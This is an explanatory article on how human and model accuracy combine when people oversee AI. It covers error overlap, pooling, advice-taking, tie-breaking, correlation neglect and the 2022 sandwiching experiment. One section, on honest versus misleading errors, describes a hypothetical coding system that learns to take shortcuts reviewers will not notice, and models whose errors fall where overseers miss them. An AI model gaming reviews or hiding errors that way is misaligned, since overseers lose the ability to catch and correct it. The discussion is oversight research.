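# How human accuracy and model accuracy together determine the outcome when people oversee AI

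## What is measured when a person checks an AI

Human oversight of an AI system means that people examine what the system produces and decide whether to accept it. Raters check whether a chatbot's statement is true, reviewers read code that a model wrote, and monitors search an automated agent's action log for sabotage. Developers also use such judgements to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for turning a raw language model into an assistant, human raters compare the model's outputs and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. A rater's mistake can therefore let a bad answer through, and may also teach the model to produce more like it.

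Checking a model's work is difficult because the model may know more about the subject than the person checking it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. A person adds nothing by accepting every answer, but would lose the benefit of the model's better knowledge by overruling it at every disagreement. How much the person does add has to be measured, starting with a count of right and wrong answers.

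### Four outcomes for every item

Suppose a person and a model each answer the same questions, and an experimenter knows the correct answers. Human accuracy is the share of questions the person gets right or, if several people vote on each question, the share the vote gets right. Human accuracy is unaided if people worked without the model and assisted if they saw any of its output. Model accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right when it answers alone. Final accuracy is the share the whole procedure, using both human and AI, gets right.

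Every item then falls into one of four cells.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | Both right | Only the human right (opportunity) |
| **Human wrong** | Only the model right (risk) | Both wrong |

The names in brackets come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). Opportunity is the share of all items on which the human is right and the model is wrong, and risk is the share on which the human is wrong and the model is right. The names make sense for someone deciding whether to replace the model's answer with the human's, since doing so corrects an error on an opportunity item and introduces one on a risk item.

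Human accuracy is the both-right cell plus opportunity, and model accuracy is the both-right cell plus risk. Subtracting one from the other gives

model accuracy − human accuracy = risk − opportunity.

The two accuracies determine the difference between risk and opportunity, but not how large each one is. If the model is ten percentage points more accurate than the person, opportunity could be 2% and risk 12%, or opportunity could be 15% and risk 25%.

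The baseline for any oversight procedure is deference, which means accepting the model's answer every time. Deference scores exactly the model's accuracy and costs no human effort. A procedure that uses the human's answer on some items and the model's on the rest has a final accuracy of

model accuracy + opportunity items given to the human − risk items given to the human,

with both terms counted as shares of all items. It beats deference only if it hands the person more opportunity items than risk items.

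In this literature, an oracle is an imaginary selector that picks the right answer whenever the human or the model has it. It is wrong only in the both-wrong cell, so its accuracy equals model accuracy plus opportunity, which is also human accuracy plus risk. Its gain over the better party is therefore the smaller of opportunity and risk. When the model is the better party, the smaller one is opportunity.

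Complementarity occurs when a person and an AI together are more accurate than either is alone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, instead required a human paired with a machine classifier to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of classifiers. This is usually a harder test, because two people together tend to do better than one.

### The same accuracies, different room for correction

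Suppose a person is right on 70% of questions and a model is right on 80%. If their errors are independent, meaning that the person's success on a question has no bearing on the model's, both are right on 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of questions, and only the person is right on 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. An oracle that always chose the right answer when either had it would be right on 80% + 14% = 94%.

If the errors are fully nested, the person also fails on every question the model gets wrong. With the person still at 70% accuracy and the model at 80%, the oracle reaches only 80%, because the person can never correct the model. At the other extreme, the two never fail on the same question, and the oracle is always right.

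| | Independent errors | Nested errors | Errors that never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 70% | 50% |
| Only the human right (opportunity) | 14% | 0% | 20% |
| Only the model right (risk) | 24% | 10% | 30% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 20% | 0% |
| Oracle accuracy | 94% | 80% | 100% |

Shi and colleagues measure the overlap by excess joint error, which is the share of items the person and the model both get wrong minus the share they would both get wrong if their errors were independent. This is the covariance of the two error indicators. It is zero in the first column, +14 points in the second and −6 in the third. Opportunity equals human accuracy times the model's error rate, minus this excess. If both accuracies are fixed, each extra point of overlap lowers opportunity and risk by one point each.

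The errors of real people and models fall somewhere between independent and nested. Shi and colleagues measured an opportunity of 12.7% on safety tasks, compared with about 22% if errors had been independent at the same accuracies. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports 8.9% on a different mix of tasks.

The accuracies alone do set an upper limit on the gain. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), a study of pairs of language models, proves that a perfect selector cannot gain more than the weaker party's accuracy or the stronger party's error rate, whichever is smaller. For accuracies of 70% and 80%, the limit is 20 points (third column of the table). If the average of the two accuracies stays the same, each further point of difference between them lowers the limit by half a point. An overseer can add at most two points to a model that is right 98% of the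 time. Those two points may still matter a great deal, because harmless and dangerous errors count equally toward accuracy.

An actual overseer does much worse than an oracle because the overseer doesn't know which cell an item is in. On a yes-or-no question, the person sees only whether the model agrees. In the independent case above, they disagree on 38% of items, and the model is right on 24 of those 38. Without other information, the person does best to side with the model every time, which is deference and scores 80%. To gain any of the 14 points, the overseer needs a signal that separates the disagreements where the human is right from those where the model is right. That signal might be confidence or a flaw in the model's explanation.

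The oracle's accuracy is also an upper limit only for methods that choose between two existing answers. When a question has more than two options, merging two sets of confidence scores can produce a third answer that neither party ranked first, though gains from this kind of merging were negligible for the pairs of language models in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*. A person who questions a model may also work out something that neither would have found alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* describes the items that both the human and the AI got wrong, 22.2% of the test set, as impossible for any human-AI combination to get right. That is true if the combination only selects one of the two answers, but it is too strong a claim if the person can discuss the question with the model.

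### Three ways of combining the judgements

The simplest arrangement is to pool separate answers. The person and the model each answer without seeing the other's answer, and a formula combines the two, typically giving more weight to the more confident one. Steyvers and colleagues did this with image labels. Because neither influences the other, any independence between their errors lasts until the answers are combined.

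In a second arrangement, the person sees the model's answer, an explanation, a list of candidate answers or the supporting evidence, and then makes the final decision. The table changes because the human answers now depend partly on the model. Final accuracy depends on how often the person accepts right advice and overrules wrong advice. Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong and the person alone would have done better. Under-reliance means rejecting the model when it is right and the person is wrong.

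Advice can change which items a person gets right without changing their average accuracy, so Shi and colleagues compute human accuracy separately for items the model gets right and items it gets wrong. In the independent example, the unaided person scores 70% on each kind. Suppose the same person, when shown the model's answer, scores 80% where the model is right and 30% where it is wrong. Overall human accuracy is still 70% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), but opportunity has fallen from 14% to 6%.

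Routing, the third arrangement, uses a rule to decide whose answer counts for each item. A typical rule keeps the model's answer when the model's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends the item to a person. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) call this hybridisation in *Human-AI Complementarity*, and they use the same word for averaging. A designer can also combine the arrangements, for example by routing low-confidence items to people and giving those people assistance.

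Routing by confidence depends partly on calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. But calibration is not enough. A model that reported 80% confidence on every question in the example would be perfectly calibrated overall, but the rule could not use that confidence to choose which questions to send to the person. The model's confidence has to be lower on the questions it gets wrong, preferably the ones the person gets right.

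### Honest errors and errors chosen to mislead

The discussion so far has covered only the rate and overlap of the model's errors, but their cause also matters a good deal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes mistakes, where the system did not know that its output would lead to harm, from misalignment, where it knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent. A system that recommends glue for keeping cheese on a pizza because it took a joke for serious advice has made a mistake. The paper defines knowing broadly, to include any reason for the output that is present in the model or its training process, whether or not the model could put that reason into words.

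A model makes honest errors where it lacks information or ability, and an ordinary person will notice some of these at once. Misleading errors fall where the person will miss them. In the 70/80 example, the person is wrong on 30% of questions. If the model's errors, which make up 20% of questions, all fall within that 30%, the result is the nested column of the table. Both accuracies are unchanged, but the person no longer has an opportunity to correct the model, because there are no questions that the person gets right and the model gets wrong.

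Opportunity cannot fall below human accuracy minus model accuracy, so a person who is more accurate than the model will always have some errors to correct, while a less accurate person may have none. If the model also gives advice, that advice may lead the person to abandon correct answers.

Training can push errors into the both-wrong cell without the model intending to deceive anyone. This can happen when errors that reviewers miss are rewarded and errors they catch are not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a hypothetical coding system whose reward depends on how many of its changes reach deployment. The system learns to take shortcuts where human reviewers are unlikely to notice them.

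Good results when a model's errors are unintentional are therefore weak evidence that people would do well with a model that misleads them. Experimenters can address this by having the model deliberately argue for wrong answers. In a debate, for example, two experts argue over an answer before a judge who knows less, and the expert assigned the wrong answer has an incentive to make the most convincing case for it. The experimenter then also chooses how often the advice is wrong, and that rate affects the score.

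### Weak overseers and strong models

Papers in this field often describe a weak overseer and a strong model. The weak party is the one less accurate on the task, and either party may be a person or a model. This framing grew out of research on scalable oversight, a term whose meaning has shifted. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), in 2016 the term meant making good use of a limited amount of human oversight during training. By 2022 the concern had shifted to human ability, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs.

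Some researchers now prefer the term "amplified oversight" to "scalable oversight". Jain and colleagues explain that "scalable" can also suggest checking a very large number of outputs, which is a separate problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the aim of amplified oversight as feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect. This remains largely a research programme, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production.

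If a model surpasses everyone at a task, nobody can fill in the table. Bowman and colleagues therefore used sandwiching, a method proposed in 2021 that picks tasks where the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only judge the results at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and clinicians would then grade it. For multiple-choice questions, an answer key can replace the experts. The design is still in use. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts direct a stronger model that builds software from their descriptions, and an expert assesses how closely the resulting specification matches what the non-experts wanted.

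Other experiments create the gap artificially, either by hiding information from the judge, such as the text that a question is about, or by using a less capable language model as the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes drawbacks of both methods. Hiding a text from a person doesn't weaken their reasoning, whereas a future model might not only know more than its overseer but also reason and argue better. A weak model may follow the arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise.

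## Separate answers compared with advice

To study pooling, Steyvers and colleagues used 1,200 photographs, each showing one of 16 things, such as a chair, a bear or a bicycle. They distorted every photograph at four levels of noise, which made 4,800 images that were hard for both people and machines. The 145 participants labelled 200 images each and rated their confidence in each label as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition neural networks labelled the same images. The researchers had trained the networks on noisy images to different degrees, so that some were less accurate than people and others more accurate.

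People and networks often failed on different images. Some images fooled at least four of the five networks, but all six people who saw them chose the right label with high confidence. Other images fooled at least five of the six people but at most one of the networks.

### How pooling works

Steyvers and colleagues pooled the labels with a Bayesian model, which uses assumptions about how labels arise to infer the most probable truth from the observed labels. Their model mainly assumes that a person or network has a hidden score for every possible label, and that the true label tends to score higher than the rest. The strength of a person or network is the size of that advantage relative to the random variation in the scores. This variation may be correlated between the person and the network, since noise that makes a bear look like a dog to a person may do the same to a network.

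A network's scores are visible because it reports a probability for each of the 16 labels. A person reports only one label and a confidence rating, so the model has to infer the person's scores from those. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the strengths and the correlation from images whose labels they gave the model, and tested the pooled answers on images they had held back.

If h is the person's strength, m the network's strength and ρ the correlation between their scores, and if both sets of scores vary equally, the strength R of the pooled answer is given by

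R² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²).

When the correlation ρ is zero, the squares of the two strengths add. For two equally strong parties, the formula reduces to R² = 2h² / (1 + ρ), so the benefit of a second opinion falls to zero as the correlation approaches 1.

The formula implies that R² exceeds m² by (h − ρm)² / (1 − ρ²), which is never negative. Ideal pooling therefore never does worse than the better party, however weak the other is. This requires knowing the strengths and the correlation, which in practice are estimated from a limited sample of labelled images.

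In Steyvers and colleagues' harder test, a mixed pair must beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. Whether it does depends on the difference in accuracy between the person and the network, which can be larger if their errors have less in common. The theoretical predictions used correlations of 0.33 between a person and a network, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two networks. At those values, the person needs at least 72% of the network's strength. On a two-option task, a person would have to be at least 73% accurate to help a network with 80% accuracy more than an equally good second network would. If the person's scores were uncorrelated with the network's, 64% accuracy would be enough.

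The data fitted this pattern. In 320 comparisons across noise levels, amounts of practice and pairs of networks, pairs of one person and one network did best only within a fairly narrow range where the two were about equally accurate. AlexNet, the weakest of the networks in some conditions, sometimes helped a person less than a second person did.

Much of the benefit came from confidence ratings. When the pooling method used only the labels, mixed pairs were right on 89.5% of the least noisy images and 63.6% of the noisiest. With both parties' confidence and a correction for each one's habitual mistakes, these figures rose to 93.3% and 74.8%. The networks' confidence helped more than the people's, probably because the networks rated all 16 labels while people rated only the one they chose.

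### Pooling people with language models

Bayesian pooling of this kind is slow to compute and hard to extend to larger teams. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a weighted vote. The task was to tell a real neuroscience abstract from a copy in which GPT-4 had changed the results. For example, the copy might say that a drug increased the firing of certain neurons when the real study found a decrease. Each of the 171 neuroscientists judged three of the 100 abstracts, and 503 judgements remained after exclusions.

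The models were three sizes of Llama 2, Meta's family of language models. The experimenters measured how predictable the two versions of an abstract were to each model and counted the more predictable version as the model's choice. They used the difference in predictability as a measure of the model's confidence.

In the weighted vote, each member's confidence is entered as a positive number if the member chose the first version and a negative number if it chose the second. A logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. It learns the weights from the other 99 abstracts, so members whose confidence better predicts the correct answer count for more.

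The three models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists on average, but adding a human judgement improved all seven teams of one, two or three models. Yáñez and colleagues compared the simpler method with the Bayesian one on three pairs, and the simpler method was more accurate on all three. It ran in seconds, while the Bayesian method took 12 to 13 days.

However, they chose conditions that favoured this result. They picked abstracts on which the accuracy gap between people and models was small, and left out the best models available at the time because a much more accurate model might have made the human unnecessary. The result shows that somewhat less accurate people can still add to a team, but not how much they would add to a far more accurate model. Other researchers have since used a model's confidence to decide whether a person or a model handles each item. The fact-checking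 experiments test this method directly.

### A formula for advice

Organisations more often show people the model's answer and let them decide. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, describe this arrangement with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well someone can tell a signal from noise. Here the signal is correct advice. If pH is the person's unaided accuracy and pM is model accuracy, then

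final accuracy = pH·pM + pH(1 − pM)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)·pM·HR.

The three terms cover the three ways of ending up with the right answer:

- pH·pM is the share of items that both get right. The formula assumes that a person who agrees with the advice keeps the answer.
- pH(1 − pM)(1 − FAR) is the share where the person is right, the model is wrong and the person rejects the advice. FAR, the false alarm rate, is how often people accept wrong advice that contradicts them.
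- (1 − pH)·pM·HR is the share where the person is wrong, the model is right and the person accepts the advice. HR, the hit rate, is how often people accept right advice that contradicts them.

Two people can have very different hit rates because one of them accepts more advice, whether it is right or wrong. Signal detection theory separates this tendency from skill by converting the hit rate (HR) and false alarm rate (FAR) to z-scores, which are positions on a bell curve measured in standard deviations. Discrimination, z(HR) − z(FAR), is higher for people who are better at telling right advice from wrong. Response bias, −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)], is positive for people who tend to reject advice and negative for people who tend to accept it.

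Suppose people accept correct advice 80% of the time and wrong advice 30% of the time, which corresponds to a discrimination of 1.37 and a slight bias towards acceptance (−0.16). The formula then gives the following results when strong parties are 90% accurate and weak parties are 60% accurate.

| Human alone | Model alone | Final accuracy | Difference from the better party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 94.5% | +4.5 points |
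| 60% | 60% | 72% | +12 points |
| 60% | 90% | 87% | −3 points |
| 90% | 60% | 84% | −6 points |

Only the matched pairs achieve complementarity, even though people use advice equally well in every row. When a weak person works with a strong model, risk items make up 36% of the total and opportunity items 6%. The person rejects a fifth of the right advice on the risk items, which lowers accuracy by 7.2 points compared with deferring to the model, and corrects 70% of the errors on the opportunity items, which raises it by 4.2. When a strong person works with a weak model, wrong advice lowers accuracy by 10.8 points compared with the person working alone, and right advice raises it by 4.8.

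The same formula shows when the person and the model together are more accurate than either alone. Accuracy can be expressed as odds, the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so 90% accuracy is odds of 9. Final accuracy exceeds the person's unaided accuracy if HR/FAR is larger than the person's odds divided by the model's. It exceeds the model's accuracy if (1 − FAR)/(1 − HR) is larger than the model's odds divided by the person's. At the rates in the example, a person with 90% accuracy and a model do better together than either does alone if the model is between about 77% and 97% accurate. For a person with 60% accuracy, the upper limit is 84%.

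These calculations assume that there are two possible answers, that errors are independent and that the two acceptance rates stay the same whatever the adviser's quality. With more than two options, the person and the model can give different wrong answers. If the errors are not independent, the shares of risk and opportunity have to be measured rather than calculated by multiplication. The assumption of fixed rates is the least realistic, since people who notice that a model is often wrong will presumably accept less of its advice.

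### How people use advice in practice

The rates in the example are optimistic. Berger and colleagues measured how often people accepted advice in ten existing datasets, with about 41,800 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, identifying lesions in colonoscopy videos, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, judging news headlines and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. When advice contradicted them, people accepted it only 34% of the time if it was right and about 20% of the time if it was wrong.

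These rates correspond to a discrimination of 0.43 and a response bias of 0.63, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to take any. The formula gives a person with 60% accuracy and a model with 90% accuracy a combined accuracy of 71%. If people were more willing to take advice, with a bias of −0.63 and the same discrimination, they would accept 80% of right advice and 66% of wrong advice. Final accuracy would then rise to 85%, still below the 90% they would reach by always taking the model's advice.

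These acceptance rates are more certain for five of the studies, which recorded the same people's answers before and after they saw advice. For the others, Berger and colleagues had to infer acceptance by comparing people who received advice with a separate group who did not.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, found similar behaviour among clinicians. They first proved a general condition for complementarity that does not require the parties' errors to be independent. If people keep every answer that they and the model agree on, the combination is more accurate than either alone if and only if people correct more of the model's errors than they introduce by rejecting right advice, and also gain more right answers from the advice than they lose because of it. The paper also cites a 2025 theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that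 a rule based only on the parties' overall accuracies generally cannot achieve complementarity.

They then applied the condition to seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI, and then gave a final diagnosis. The two right-hand columns of the table are derived from the counts in the paper and cover only cases where the clinician and the AI disagreed.

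| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | With advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| Heart rhythms on ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
| Bleeding risk in endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Inflammatory lesions in endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis in endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
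| Colorectal lesions in endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |

Advice made the clinicians' diagnoses more accurate in all seven studies, but clinicians with advice were more accurate than the AI alone in only the last three. In those three, the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI before seeing its advice. The largest gain comes from the smallest study, in which seven orthopaedists read twelve X-rays. The orthopaedists also changed some diagnoses on which they had already agreed with the AI.

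The main problem in the four failures was under-reliance on the AI. Campagner and colleagues instead explain them as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest otherwise. In the MRI study, the radiologists kept their own answer in 202 of the 223 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. They lost accuracy because they also rejected the AI's answer in 238 of the 284 cases where it was right and they were wrong. In the other three failures, clinicians also resisted at least 84% of wrong advice and accepted at most 41% of right advice.

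*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found the same pattern. The combination tended to beat both people and AI alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. On average across all the experiments, combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, though they usually did better than people without AI.

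Reluctance to take advice would produce this lopsided result. People who mostly keep their own answers lose little accuracy by doing so if they are more accurate than the model, but lose a lot if the model is more accurate. At the acceptance rates that Berger and colleagues measured, a person who is 90% accurate, advised by a model that is 60% accurate, would score about 5 percentage points lower than the person alone. If the person is 60% accurate and the model 90%, the score would be 19 points lower than the model's alone. The meta-analysis cannot show that reluctance is the cause, because the experiments with a stronger AI may also have differed from the others in their tasks, participants and displays.

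### Breaking ties with a second person

If people use advice badly, a designer can stop giving it to them. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. This amounts to a majority vote of two people and a model, except that the second person only works on the disagreements.

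They simulated the procedure on the ten datasets. For every case, they took each possible pair of people who had answered without AI, applied the rule and calculated how often the result was correct. They then compared this with the accuracy of people who had received advice on the same cases.

Breaking ties was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled difference was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). The evidence within single datasets is weaker, with intervals that include zero in four of the ten.

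The same formula can describe the tie-breaker. If errors are independent, the second person sides with the AI at the rate pH when its answer is right and 1 − pH when it is wrong. The table compares the tie-breaker with advice, using the measured acceptance rates of 34% and 20% for advice.

| Human alone | Model alone | With advice | With a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 97% |
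| 60% | 60% | 63% | 65% |
| 60% | 90% | 71% | 79% |
| 90% | 60% | 85% | 92% |

The tie-breaker does better in every row. But with a weak person and a strong model, both procedures do much worse than deferring to the model. People who accepted 80% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, as in the earlier example, would also beat the tie-breaker in both rows with a weak person.

In practice, the tie-breakers' errors were not independent of the AI's. They sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right, but against it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. They had not seen the AI's answer, so it could not have influenced them. More likely, the cases an AI gets wrong are also hard for people. People who received advice did much better on those cases, rejecting 80% of the wrong answers that contradicted their own. Tie-breaking still gave better results overall because the AI was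 right 77% of the time, so its wrong answers were less common.

Across the datasets, the AI was right and the person wrong in about 21% of cases (risk), and the reverse was true in about 13% (opportunity). These averages imply final accuracy of roughly 73% or 74% with advice and 77% with a tie-breaker. The AI alone also achieved about 77%. The calculation is rough because the datasets differ a good deal, but it suggests that using a tie-breaker, though better than giving advice, is not generally better than deferring to the AI. In the study of fake hotel reviews, unaided people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so a three-way vote that included two such people could not match the AI alone.

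The procedure also uses more labour. A second person had to answer in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, whereas each advised person worked alone. Part of the gain therefore comes from an extra human opinion. Whether the extra labour is worthwhile depends on the task. For example, avoiding a missed cancer may matter far more than saving a second radiologist's time.

Explanations did not remove the difference. Four of the datasets included versions in which the AI also explained its answer, for instance by highlighting the words that had influenced it most. Breaking ties was more accurate in 11 of these 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three all came from the hotel reviews, where the tie-breakers did little better than chance. Expert dermatologists who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only the AI's diagnosis.

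### Differences in expertise

A less accurate person has more to gain from a good model but may be worse at recognising when the model is wrong. In the studies where the same people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted participants into three equal groups by unaided accuracy. Advice improved accuracy in all three groups. Breaking ties improved it further, by 8 points for the least accurate group, 3.2 for the middle group and 1.9 for the most accurate.

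These averages don't show how much the result depends on the second person, who breaks ties. Pairing the least accurate participants with a tie-breaker from the top group raised accuracy by 17 points compared with giving them advice. For participants in the top group, a tie-breaker from the same group raised it by 5.6 points. With a tie-breaker from the bottom group, accuracy was 1 to 3.3 points lower than with advice. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest reserving the most skilled people for disagreements. For example, a senior doctor would review only the cases where a junior doctor and the AI differ.

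The groups showed no systematic difference in how they used advice. People with low accuracy should accept more advice than people with high accuracy, because the model is more likely to be right when it contradicts them, but they didn't. This gives some support for treating acceptance rates as fixed when comparing people of different ability, although it doesn't show that the rates would stay fixed if the model changed.

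### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also take advice too seriously. Suppose a doctor reads an X-ray and suspects pneumonia, and an AI analysing the same X-ray also reports pneumonia. If the doctor treats this as independent confirmation, the doctor counts the same evidence twice. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically when correlation neglect makes advice harmful.

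In their model, there are many small clues about an unknown quantity, and the person and the AI each average some of them. Overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable the AI is and weights its estimate accordingly, but wrongly believes that the two sets of clues are separate. Someone who corrected for the overlap could never do worse with the AI than without it.

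Reliability here means precision, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate. Let t₀ be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, tH the precision of the person's evidence and tA that of the AI's, and let λ be the overlap. The person's expected squared error with advice is then

1/T + 2λtA/T², where T = t₀ + tH + tA.

The first part is the error the person would have if the clues were separate. The second is the extra error from overlap, which is zero when λ is zero.

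If the person already knows fewer than half of the AI's clues, advice always helps, however weak the AI is. Above one half, advice makes the person less accurate if the AI is weak and more accurate if it is stronger. Above a second threshold, equal to ½ + tH/(2(t₀ + tH)), an assisted person is never more accurate than both the unaided person and the AI. This threshold is 75% when the person's evidence is as precise as the prior knowledge.

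In that case, with both precisions set to 1 and an overlap of 67%, the person's expected error alone is 0.50. Advice from an AI with a precision of 0.3 raises it to 0.51. Advice from an AI with a precision of 0.9 lowers it to 0.49, which is also below the AI's own error of 0.53. At a precision of 1.3, the assisted person's error is 0.46, but the AI's own error is only 0.43. So if the AI keeps improving and the person never learns to allow for the overlap, deferring to the AI eventually becomes the best policy.

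Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mainly on the field. A more capable AI that draws more clues from the same pool will find new and familiar ones in about the same proportions. New kinds of input, such as extra sensors, could change those proportions.

The paper is purely theoretical and assumes a person who gives the AI's estimate full weight, while the people in the datasets above mostly ignored advice that contradicted them. The two findings are compatible because the theory also covers cases where the person and the AI agree. A doctor who treats the AI's agreement as independent proof may become overconfident without changing the diagnosis, and a count of right and wrong answers would not show that overconfidence. Double-counting also differs from the correlation in pooled answers, because a pooling formula can estimate the correlation from past cases and adjust the weights,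 while a person reading advice has to adjust unaided.

### Less accurate advisers

Comparing datasets changes both the task and the adviser, so a cleaner test keeps the task the same and makes the advice worse. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) did this in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* for two tasks, one about art and one about sarcasm, each with two possible answers. They started with advice that was right about 80% of the time, then shifted the AI's answers so that accuracy fell to about 70% and then about 60%. The table gives the AI's exact accuracy on each task beside the final accuracy when people always made the decision after seeing its advice.

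| Level of advice | Art: AI alone | Art: with advice | Sarcasm: AI alone | Sarcasm: with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 80% | 77.7% | 76.8% | 77.6% | 72.2% |
| About 70% | 69.8% | 69.5% | 73.7% | 69.9% |
| About 60% | 59.6% | 61.8% | 63.1% | 67.3% |

At the two higher levels of AI accuracy, always following the AI was more accurate than letting people decide. At the lowest level, letting people decide added 2.2 points on art and 4.2 on sarcasm. Worse advice still lowered final accuracy in both tasks. People made up for little of the AI's decline on art, where its accuracy fell by 18 points and final accuracy fell by 15. They made up for more of it on sarcasm, where final accuracy fell by 5 points after a 14.5-point drop in the AI's accuracy.

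However, Gao and colleagues simulated the human responses, using a model fitted to an earlier experiment in which the advice had its original accuracy. The simulated people respond to each piece of advice as the original participants would have, and cannot lose trust in the AI after a run of bad answers. The figures therefore describe people who do not know that the AI has become less accurate.

The same paper also analyses real assessments by 159 radiologists. Radiologists with AI advice can do better than the AI alone on one question about an image and worse on another. The score is one minus the average distance between the reported probability of a condition and the correct answer. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, radiologists with AI advice scored 0.771 and the AI alone 0.697 on a test set of 65 X-rays. For abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest, radiologists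 with advice scored 0.743 and the AI alone 0.768.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) used data from real people to study how they react when an adviser gets worse. In a chess experiment, the quality of the AI's help dropped partway through. The players' performance fell sharply and then partly recovered as they adapted, which suggests that acceptance rates change with experience. The experiment recorded only ten trials after the drop, too few to show whether players would have recovered fully.

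For tasks with a single round of advice, Liu takes only the items where the AI is wrong and compares people's accuracy before and after the advice. This separates the harm done by the advice from the difficulty of the items. Wrong advice lowered the accuracy of both ordinary people judging art and professionals in dermatology. The errors in these studies were not deliberate, and advisers that are wrong on purpose may do more damage.

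In the art study, participants whose accuracy fell less when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. Participants appear to have differed more in their general willingness to take advice than in their ability to judge it. If the experiment had tested people only with wrong advice, those least willing to take advice would have looked like the best overseers.

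## Answering hard questions with an unreliable chatbot

In most of the experiments above, people saw one piece of advice and either accepted or rejected it. With a chatbot, they can also ask follow-up questions, request its reasoning and check whether its answers are consistent. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tried out their sandwiching design by testing whether non-experts could get correct answers this way from a model that often made mistakes.

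### The 2022 experiment

The questions came from two existing sets of four-option questions. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a collection of exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY tests understanding of short stories of about 5,000 words. Each story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes per question, while the model had the full text.

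The model was a dialogue assistant made by the AI company Anthropic. Participants had to either copy each question into the chat or ask it in their own words, and they could reset the conversation to clear the model's record of what it had said. Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it, and learned the correct answer after each question.

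| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, reasoning first | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the third row, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times for each question, and a second model trained on human preferences picked the best attempt. People with the model were still about 10 percentage points more accurate than the model alone, even with this stronger baseline. Bowman and colleagues concluded that researchers could already study scalable oversight with existing models, and that plain conversation worked surprisingly well as a technique, though imperfectly.

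The researchers did not consider this method safe for high-stakes decisions. Access to the model raised participants' average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, a larger increase than in their accuracy. When the group vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on an MMLU question, it was right only 81% of the time.

The results also exclude one person from each group of five. These two people scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model, and the design requires participants who score below it. Excluding them is reasonable for that purpose, but it removes the people the model was least likely to help and leaves only four people in each group.

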